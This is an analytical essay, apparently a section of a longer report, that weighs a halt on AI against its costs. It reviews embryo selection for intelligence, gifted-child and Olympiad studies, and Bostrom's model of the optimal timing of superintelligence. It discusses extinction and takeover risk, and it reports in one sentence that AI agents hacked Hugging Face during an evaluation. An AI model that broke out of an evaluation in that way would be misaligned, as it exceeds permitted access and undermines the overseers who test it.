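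The most serious objection is the history of eugenics. In the early twentieth century, governments in Europe and North America sterilised people they considered unfit, often for supposed low intelligence, and Nazi Germany went on to mass murder. Defenders of embryo selection answer that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, and that modern clinics leave the decision to parents. Visscher and colleagues do not want the state to impose a view of what makes a good life. This defence fits a private clinic better than a national programme to produce scientists. A government that paid for embryo selection because it needed more physicists would have its own view of which children are desirable, even if every couple were free to refuse.

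The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of the researchers behind the editing model, argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to select the child with the best chance of a good life. Ishii worries that parents will treat a selected child as a product and be disappointed, since upbringing, chance and the child's own wishes also strongly affect how the child turns out. Parents already pay for tutors and music lessons with similar hopes, and some are disappointed too. But a gain of 3 points is too small to notice in one child, so a clinic that encourages such hopes is misleading its customers.

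### How much computing the research needs

A computing freeze would hardly slow the search for variants. Comparing ten million variants with the test results of a million people, at ten operations per comparison, would take 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 chip could in principle perform in a tenth of a second. Real studies use more elaborate statistics, but even if they needed ten thousand times as much computation, the total of 10^18 FLOP would be a ten-thousandth of the lowest threshold at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires AI training to be reported. The genetic data, about 2.5 terabytes, would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

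Reading whole genomes to find rare variants takes more computing, because each genome has to be assembled from millions of short fragments. This takes very roughly 30 hours per genome on a single processor core. Ten million genomes would take 300 million core-hours, or a little over six months on 1,000 servers with 64 cores each, which existing data centres could easily manage.

A halt on AI would have more effect on the search for variants to edit. Models trained on DNA sequences can help predict which of several neighbouring variants changes how a gene works. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter, training it took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft agreement's ceiling. Biologists could keep using Evo 2 under the agreement, but training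 a larger successor would require an exemption. They can also test variants directly by editing cells in the laboratory, which is slower but needs almost no computing.

The larger obstacles are outside computing. Karavani and colleagues expected that doubling the gain in intelligence, to around 7 IQ points when choosing among ten embryos, would require data from about ten million people. Few of the people whose DNA is already on file have taken a good intelligence test. Making human eggs and showing that edited monkeys stay healthy would take years of laboratory work, however fast the computers were.

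## Whether more able people would produce more discoveries, and when

Raising intelligence before birth would help science only if more intelligent people make more discoveries. Psychologists have tested this mainly by giving children hard exams and counting their patents and papers decades later.

### Precocious children in middle age

In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following teenagers with high IQs, but few of them became distinguished scientists. Clynes (2016) reports in *How to raise a genius* that Terman had turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have caught them. In 1972 he gave 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Because the exam was meant for older students,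 it was hard enough to separate the very good from the exceptional. Stanley's project became the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed about 5,000 people.

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. Four decades later, they had published 7,572 refereed articles and held 681 patents, an average of 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents each, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. By comparison, fewer than 1% of Americans ever publish a scientific paper and about 1% get a patent, according to *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), a review by the study's directors, Lubinski and Benbow.

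Lubinski and Benbow reject the popular theory that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. If the theory were right, making gifted children more gifted would be pointless. Lubinski and Benbow split more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had done better than the bottom quarter on doctorates, papers and patents. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) found the same pattern among people with the same level of degree, which suggests that high scorers did not do better only because they got into good universities. Wai and Brown's review of the wider research, *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021), also found little consistent evidence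 for a threshold.

The advantage may not rise very steeply at the top, though. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups that scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Between 37% and 44% earned doctorates, but only 4.3% to 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities. The tenure rate is at most twice that of the top 1%, for a level of ability a hundred times as rare. The comparison is rough, because these groups were younger at follow-up and included people with mainly verbal talents, many of whom never wanted to be scientists.

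Across the whole population, the link between ability and scientific achievement looks weak. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.19, so ability accounts for under 4% of the variation. Much of that research relies on self-reported achievements. Also, most people, bright or not, never do any science, so one would expect a low correlation even if ability made a large difference to rare outcomes such as patents.

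Opportunity is harder to rule out. Many children with high scores at 13 had already been to good schools, and they got more help because of their scores. Clynes reports that participants who skipped a school year were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than similarly able ones who didn't. Part of that gap may arise because the keenest children are the ones who skip. Clynes also notes that American programmes for gifted children have mostly reached those from better-off families.

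The kind of ability matters too. Stanley tested 563 participants on spatial reasoning, such as picturing the cross-section of a solid object. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the type of work they produced, and spatial ability for another 7.5%. Selecting embryos by a general intelligence score might therefore do little to improve some of the skills that engineers and experimenters need.

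### Olympiad scores and country of birth

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) studied an even more select group, the 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Everyone gets the same problems, so scores can be compared between countries.

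The average participant scored 16 out of 42. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one standard deviation, 11 points, therefore corresponds to about a third more publications. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success.

The gap widens for the greatest achievements. Among people who earned a mathematics doctorate, an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as a graduate of one of the top ten departments. But only about nine Olympiad participants (0.2%) won one, so the ratio could easily have been much higher or lower.

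Country of birth also made a large difference. Among participants with the same score, 26% of those from rich countries earned a mathematics doctorate, and those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to do so. Agarwal and Gaule report that participants from low-income countries also had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but these figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which convert to gaps of roughly 29% and 43%.

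Lack of opportunity is the obvious explanation, since poor countries have weaker universities and fewer research posts. But students there may train harder for the Olympiad because a medal helps them more, in which case the same score would reflect less talent. Some may prefer better-paid work. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that those who did not become mathematicians had moved into other academic subjects or prominent industry jobs, though they could not trace everyone.

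If participants from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more. This estimate leaves out teenagers whom nobody discovered. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals.

Both studies show that early test scores predict later discoveries, even among the most able. Neither tested the effect of raising a person's ability. A child who gains ten points from embryo selection might do as well as a child who would have scored that high without it, but no one has observed this.

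### How a small shift changes the top of the range

If exceptional people matter most, a small rise in average intelligence could have a large effect. On a normal curve, an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, and 0.135% of people exceed it. If everyone gained ten points, 145 would be 2.33 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.98% would exceed it, about seven times as many.

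| IQ above | Share today | If everyone gains 3 points | If everyone gains 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 9.1% | 12.9% (1.4 times) | 25.2% (2.8 times) |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.26% (1.9 times) | 0.98% (7.3 times) |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.007% (2.3 times) | 0.043% (13.5 times) |

Choosing among ten embryos would currently add about three points. A gain of ten points would need better methods. The row for 160 is mostly theoretical, since tests measure poorly at that level and real scores may not follow the curve. The cut-off at 145 is arbitrary. Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average of about 140 among physicists with doctorates, so many working physicists must score below the cut-off.

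The sevenfold increase depends on everyone taking part. If only 1% of children gain ten points, the share above 145 rises by about 6%, from 0.135% to 0.143% (0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 0.98%). If those children gain only three points, the increase is under 1%.

It also matters who the 1% are. If they come from families whose children would have averaged 115 without treatment, a ten-point gain would raise the number of people above 145 by a third to a half, depending on how much children in such families vary. The effect is larger because far more of these children would already be near 145. Public funding that gave priority to the worst off would be fairer but would produce fewer exceptional scientists at first.

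### From birth to independent research

Scientists typically begin independent research between the ages of 25 and 30. Exceptional children can progress faster. Joseph Bates, whose talent prompted Stanley's study, had two degrees by 17. But even among the Olympiad participants who earned a mathematics doctorate, one in ten took more than 13 years after their last competition to finish it.

Suppose that treated births begin in 2030, that researchers become independent at 28 and work until 68, and that the same number of people are born each year. The first treated researchers would start in 2058. By 2070, only 12 of the 40 birth years represented in the workforce could include treated researchers, and the workforce would not turn over completely until 2098.

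The table shows the increase in the number of people of research age with an IQ above 145. Modest uptake means 1% of births from the start. Wide uptake means the share rises by 2.5 percentage points a year until it reaches half in 2050. For comparison, IVF of any kind now accounts for only 2% to 3% of American births.

| Year | Modest uptake, 3 points | Modest uptake, 10 points | Wide uptake, 3 points | Wide uptake, 10 points |
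| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2060 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2070 | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| 2090 | 0.7% | 5% | 25% | 170% |

Even wide uptake would therefore do almost nothing before 2060. Finding talented people who are already alive is much faster. An 18-year-old who did well at this year's Olympiad and got a scholarship could have a doctorate by the late 2030s.

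### Rare minds or accumulated tools

How much a 28% rise in the number of exceptional people would matter depends on what limits progress. One view is that the limit is individual thinking, and that a small number of very able people make the breakthroughs everyone else builds on. The other is that progress depends at least as much on existing knowledge, instruments, experiments and the cooperation of many people, which is why no one, however intelligent, could build a spacecraft alone.

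The Olympiad results are the best evidence for the importance of rare talent. Among people who were all exceptional at 18, the stronger performers went on to produce much more, and the gap was widest for the most important work. Agarwal and Gaule argue that other mathematicians could not easily replace what the missing ones would have produced. But their data show who published, not how much later others would have made the same discoveries. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. If someone else would have made a discovery five years later, a genius brings it forward by five years, which is valuable but worth much less than the whole discovery.

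Mathematics is also the subject where individual ability should matter most, because mathematicians need little equipment. Experimenters may be limited more by their instruments than by their ability. The link may also be weaker for inventors. Agarwal and Gaule cite a Finnish study that found only a fairly weak relation between visual and spatial IQ, as measured by the army, and becoming an inventor.

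Judging by history, tools and cooperation seem to matter more than individual ability. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, yet they made almost no technological progress. Since then, the stock of tools and knowledge has grown, and so has the number of people who share it. Computers have far surpassed people at calculation since about 1950, but this has not made the economy grow faster. World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. Some technologies are also approaching limits that greater intelligence cannot remove. Large electric motors, for example, already turn more than 90% of the energy they use into motion.

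The historical evidence, however, is weaker than it looks. The world's population has grown more than a thousandfold in 20,000 years, so the number of exceptionally able people has probably grown about as much. Nobody can separate their contribution from that of better tools. Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and calculation is a narrow skill. The slowdown since the 1960s has other possible causes, such as ideas getting harder to find.

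The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America after 1992 barely changed the number of papers published there. This suggests that, even in mathematics, talented people add little when institutions have no room for them. However, a count of papers may miss the most valuable work.

The two views are easier to reconcile field by field than for science as a whole. Very able people probably make a disproportionate share of theoretical advances, but in medicine and engineering their ideas have to wait for trials, machines and money. If so, a larger number of such people would speed up theory a good deal and the rest of science much less. The size of the difference is uncertain because neither study of gifted children measured the effect on a whole field.

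### What each could add by 2040 and 2070

The growth model can put both views on the same scale as redirected talent. As in the example for redirected researchers, suppose knowledge grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. On the rare-talent view, suppose research input rises in proportion to the number of people with IQs above 145, which is generous because it gives no weight to anyone else. On the tools view, suppose each IQ point makes a researcher 1% more productive. That number is a guess meant to represent a real but modest effect. All the enhancement rows assume a ten-point gain.

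| Source of extra research | Extra knowledge by 2040 | Extra knowledge by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 redirected researchers from 2030 | 0.09% | 0.23% |
| 500,000 additional researchers from 2030 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Enhancement, modest uptake, rare-talent view | 0 | 0.1% |
| Enhancement, modest uptake, tools view | 0 | 0.002% |
| Enhancement, wide uptake, rare-talent view | 0 | 1.0% |
| Enhancement, wide uptake, tools view | 0 | 0.02% |

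The rows for redirected and additional researchers assume that governments pay for new posts and refill them when people retire. They also count each person as an average researcher, although AI staff are probably more able than average. This difference would matter most if the rare-talent view is right.

By 2040, only the redirected and additional researchers would have contributed anything. Enhancement could match half a million extra researchers by 2070, but only if half of all births were treated by 2050, treatment added ten points, and rare talent were the main limit on progress. If treatment added three points, the 1.0% in the table would fall to 0.15%.

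Enhancement would have most of its effect after 2070, as treated people came to fill the research workforce. If half of all newborns continued to gain ten points, knowledge would eventually be about 60% higher on the rare-talent view. On the tools view it would be only 1.6% higher, the same as the eventual gain from 500,000 more researchers.

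## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk avoided

A halt would lead to deaths if it delayed medicine that stronger AI could have provided, and save lives if it prevented a catastrophe. How these effects compare depends partly on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whether or not there is a halt, matter. On the impersonal view, the possible lives of future generations matter too, and extinction would prevent all of them.

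Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that, on the person-affecting view, even a high risk can be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, whereas critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, but about 170,000 people already die every day from causes unrelated to AI.

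### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and at a constant 0.07% people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy as long as

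(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after success were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%. Even 33% is well above the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider enough to justify stopping for decades.

Most people are more cautious about their lives than this arithmetic implies. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. In his later models, Bostrom allows for this by using a curve from health economics, on which each extra year counts for less than the one before. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times. The break-even risk falls, but only to about 93%.

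### Choosing when to launch

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

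years if the launch happens at time t. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the life expectancy afterwards. The best launch time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the formula gives the following waits in years. The percentages across the top are the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

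| Risk today | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

A short wait is enough if safety research goes very fast. If it goes very slowly, waiting achieves little, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once unless the risk is very high. Waits of more than ten years appear only in the bottom two rows.

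The formula also implies that the risk people should accept at launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), doesn't depend on the risk they started with. In the model, launch comes once the risk falls to 32% if research removes 5% of the risk each year, or to 19% if it removes 10%.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. Some people care less about years in the distant future, so they value a 1,400-year life less. With a discount rate of 3% a year and research that removes 10% of the risk a year, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 15%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk would then wait 2.6 years instead of eight months. If life after success is twice as good, however, the acceptable risk rises to 25%, and the same person should launch at once. Even an infinitely good life would raise the acceptable risk only to 34%, because waiting improves people's chance of reaching it.

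Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving priority to the worst off shortens the ideal delay. One could object that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, and that the young have the stronger claim. He replies that old age is unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

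### Moving fast, then pausing

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the dangerous system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help with their work. He imagines that progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, at today's pace for several years, and slow for a long time after that. In one scenario, where the system would normally take five years to arrive, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

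He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A developer can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

This is an argument against halting AI at its present level, since a halt now would use up public patience during the years when safety research achieves least. But it assumes that companies can stop at the last moment, when a competitor may be only months behind, and that the system is safe to study before anyone deploys it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, so a dangerous system may cause harm before its official launch.

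### A rule for waiting

A rougher calculation shows the tradeoff more directly. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. Suppose a successful superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, but launching it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A year's delay then forgoes the 80% chance of saving 62 million people, or about 50 million expected lives. Delay saves more lives than it loses if each year of it lowers the extinction risk by more than 50/82, or about 0.6 percentage points.

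In general, delay pays while

yearly fall in the risk > mortality × chance of success

Differentiating Bostrom's formula for E(t) gives the same rule, except that the exact version subtracts m₁ from the right-hand side to account for the ordinary year people live while they wait. I leave this term out because it is only 0.07 percentage points if success brings 1,400 years of life.

Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, because a constant rate has to be that high to give people an average of 40 more years. Real death rates are much lower now and rise as people age. If everyone who survives until the launch gets the same 1,400 years, the loss from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the current rate of 0.75% is the better number. For a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at 2.5% and about 11 years at 0.75%. The second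 figure is somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the wait.

The rule also shows why people of different ages may disagree about waiting. A 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying this year should want to wait if each year of delay lowers a 20% risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. Someone about 80, whose chance of dying this year is perhaps 5%, should want to wait only if each year of delay lowers the 20% risk by at least 4 points.

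### If medicine improves during the halt

Continued science affects the result by lowering the death rate. If medicine halved the death rate during a halt, a 20% risk would have to fall by only 0.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting. The optimal wait in the last example would increase from 11 years to about 19.

The effect is largest for long halts. With a starting risk of 20% and annual mortality of 0.75%, no wait longer than about 30 years is worthwhile on the person-affecting view, even if it removes the risk completely. By then more than a fifth of today's population would have died, which is worse than a 20% chance that everyone dies now. With half that mortality, the limit is about 60 years. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest having genetically engineered geniuses guide humanity through the transition. If embryos were treated in 2030, the first of these researchers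 would only start work around 2058, close to the 30-year limit. But Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain without such help, and at that level of risk almost any wait is worthwhile.

Halving mortality would, however, take 35 years if death rates at every age fell by 2% a year, and an ageing population would hide part of the gain. After ten years, death rates would be 18% lower, and the required reduction in risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 points. Medical progress therefore makes a long halt much easier to defend, but a short one only slightly easier. Medicine is also one of the fields that a halt on AI would damage little in the first decade, because trials take so long anyway.

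People could also take expected progress into account before it arrives. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, certain to arrive within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as would die in less than ten years at current rates (five years at the full death rate and 45 at a tenth of it). But most of his calculations don't include such a breakthrough, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He thinks that if mortality changed suddenly around the time very capable AI arrived, it would more likely rise, because of new biological weapons, drones or war.

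### What the rule leaves out

The yearly fall in the risk is the least certain number, because nobody has measured the risk itself, let alone how fast a halt would reduce it. A fall of 0.6 percentage points from 20% means removing 3% of the risk each year, which seems modest for a research field with time to work. But a halt that banned experiments on stronger systems might also slow safety research, and a year of waiting would then achieve less than a year of research does now.

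Safety research could also advance in jumps. The rule looks only one year ahead, so following it would mean launching today even if a major advance were due in five years. Evaluating a longer wait requires comparing the risk at the start with the risk at the end. A ten-year halt would have to reduce a 20% risk to about 14% to break even, or to 17% if mortality were half as high.

The rule assumes that success would save everyone, but superintelligence might not cure ageing, or might help only those who could pay. If it prevented half of all deaths, the required fall in risk would be 0.3 points. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the ordinary years before it would matter far more, and with Bostrom's higher mortality the required fall would drop from 1.9 points a year to 0.3.

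Dangers other than AI, such as wars and pandemics, count against waiting because they add to the deaths during a delay. Existing AI systems also count against it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI laboratory. A month's pause gives the laboratory time for research that reduces future danger, but its current systems remain a danger for another month. The comparison assumes that the laboratory resumes exactly where it left off, which would not be true if it gained more computing power during the pause.

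Finally, the rule treats death as the worst outcome. A superintelligence could also leave people alive under a cruel government that no one could ever remove. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a further reason to wait.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that one can read the risk of catastrophe as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose, then, that someone offered to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call this offer monstrous, but under the simple model it is as good as Bostrom's gamble, because everyone's life expectancy is the same in both.

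The comparison gets worse for Bostrom if people care even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas his gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. The same reasoning applies to his more careful models, where a launch at 32% risk looks, from the person-affecting view, like an agreement to kill almost a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

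Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. People who care about equality may also object more to the lottery, because it leaves some dead and others nearly immortal. These replies are fair, but they imply that life expectancy alone can't settle the question. Anyone who accepts them needs a further reason to think a launch at 32% is permissible.

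### Children, consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position abhorrent. He accuses Bostrom of arguing at length for speed while leaving himself able to say, if anyone objects, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that his analysis supports no particular policy, but readers can easily lose sight of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to pause, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

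Häggström also correctly points out that launching at once is sometimes the best choice in the models when the risk is 95%. This happens only if safety research makes almost no progress, which in the basic model means removing less than 0.06% of the risk each year.

His better objection is that Bostrom counts years and quality of life but not most of the other things people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A majority can also impose a halt on dying people who would have taken the risk, but a halt, unlike extinction, leaves later generations free to choose differently.

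Many people would give up a long life for their children. Bostrom argues that this concern largely cancels out, because grandparents who want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want to speed it up to help their grandparents. His argument counts only people already alive, so it leaves out the wishes of parents who hope for grandchildren not yet born and of anyone who simply wants humanity to continue.

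It is hard to say how strongly people want humanity to survive, apart from wanting to live long themselves. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on present voters than on future ones, but countries do plan the storage of nuclear waste for centuries. Even a little concern for humanity's survival is enough to change the result. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, the launch date in the basic model is nine years away, with a risk of 32% and a life expectancy of 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

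### Counting future lives

The case for caution is much stronger on the impersonal view. Bostrom also wrote the best-known statement of this case, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), in which he estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With 10^13 stars and 10 billion people around each, the total is 10^23 people. Every second of delay therefore loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

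Bostrom nonetheless favors caution over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a one-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That is about one six-millionth of the 0.6 points in the person-affecting calculation.

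Counting other causes of extinction raises the threshold, because each year of waiting carries a risk that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends humanity first. This yearly risk replaces mortality in the rule for waiting. If it were 0.1%, a guess for illustration, a 20% risk from AI would have to fall by 0.08 percentage points a year to justify waiting, which is still much less than 0.6. Better medicine would hardly change this threshold, because ordinary deaths don't threaten the species.

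Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives a different answer. Someone who holds it must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them. In his 2026 paper, he calculates that balance numerically.

Some utilitarians deny that the impersonal argument supports delaying AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that replaced humanity might build its own. If the members of that civilisation could be happy, a strict utilitarian should count their happiness like anyone else's. These utilitarians argue that calling the loss of humanity a catastrophe for the whole future gives the human species a special value that utilitarianism does not recognise. On their view, the case for delay has to rest on the harm to people alive now, which brings it back to the person-affecting trade-off.

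The reply is right that arguments for delay often assume an AI civilisation would be worthless. Nobody knows whether AI systems will be conscious or what they will value, but that uncertainty doesn't remove the case for delay. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much, on average, as a human one. The missing 10% of an astronomical future would still be an enormous loss, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a million years of delay. The argument fails only if AI successors would be at least as good as people on average, and I see no strong reason to expect that of systems that had just killed everyone. Supporters of a halt also needn't be utilitarians. Most people value human civilisation for its own sake and don't think they need a theory to justify it.

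### Growth against extinction

Lost economic growth is a weaker argument against a halt than lost lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The society should continue as long as

growth rate / yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so for them it is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 10 and the AI is worth running. At 2% it is 5, and the society should switch the AI off at once.

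As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop once the value of a year of life reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists describe with a parameter called γ. These are the results for a risk of 1% a year:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
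| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and even infinite wealth would add little to the life of someone already comfortable. Poor people have more to gain, so they should accept more risk. Jones admits that he made up the two risk levels he compares. Moving from one to the other cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero, so little can be concluded without knowing the real level of risk.

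Jones finds an important exception when AI also reduces mortality. Large risks can then become acceptable again, even when γ is high, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. In both his model and Bostrom's, the strongest argument against a halt is therefore about medicine. But Jones keeps the yearly risk constant, whereas in Bostrom's model safety research lowers it over time. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to let a society pause while safety improves. A 2025 correction to an error in the code revealed that some pauses are worthwhile.

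### Staying at a dangerous stage

Both models leave open whether a world without superintelligence would be safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that because some dangerous technologies already exist, slowing technology can make an eventual catastrophe more likely. If the present stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If progress were twice as fast, this stage would last 25 years and carry about half the risk. If progress stopped for good, the risk would keep adding up, reaching 63% after a thousand years.

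Their second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk may first rise with development and then fall. In an earlier version of the theory, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that the present may be a "time of perils", when people can already destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to pay for enough protection. Faster growth would shorten this period.

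The argument works better for dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, than for dangers that come from inventing one. In a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation can avoid the dangers of invention, because nobody runs the risky experiments. Faster growth leaves the total risk from these experiments unchanged unless it makes each one more dangerous, as when safety checks can't keep up. They still conclude that the safest rate of growth is above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk. In that version's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they write that the safest rate "may easily be high".

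Readers of the 2020 model questioned whether the risk would stay constant in a stagnant world. One comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion, suggests that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the yearly risk would soon drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new weapons. I doubt it would drop so far, since the old weapons would remain, but people might get better at living with them. Another comment there objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. If so, a treaty might make them safer even though getting richer won't.

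These results apply only partly to a halt on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a change in the speed of all technology, whereas a halt would stop one field while letting vaccines, early-warning systems and most other protection improve. In the growth model, ten years without an increase in computing leave science with only 0.5% less knowledge, so a halt would barely set back safety technology or wealth at first. Superintelligence is also mainly a danger of the second kind, because most of the risk comes when someone builds it. Stopping just before that point avoids the risk for as long as the halt holds.

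Other dangers matter more if a halt lasts several decades. If they pose a combined risk of 0.1% a year, a 50-year halt would have to cut AI risk from 20% to below 16% to improve humanity's chance of survival.

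## How long a halt could last and how it could end

A ban on more capable AI would not by itself hold AI at a fixed level, because programmers find better methods, factories make more chips, and scientists in other fields may learn things that help someone build AI. Governments that wanted a halt to last for decades would have to keep tightening it or find a safe way to end it.

### Better methods under a cap

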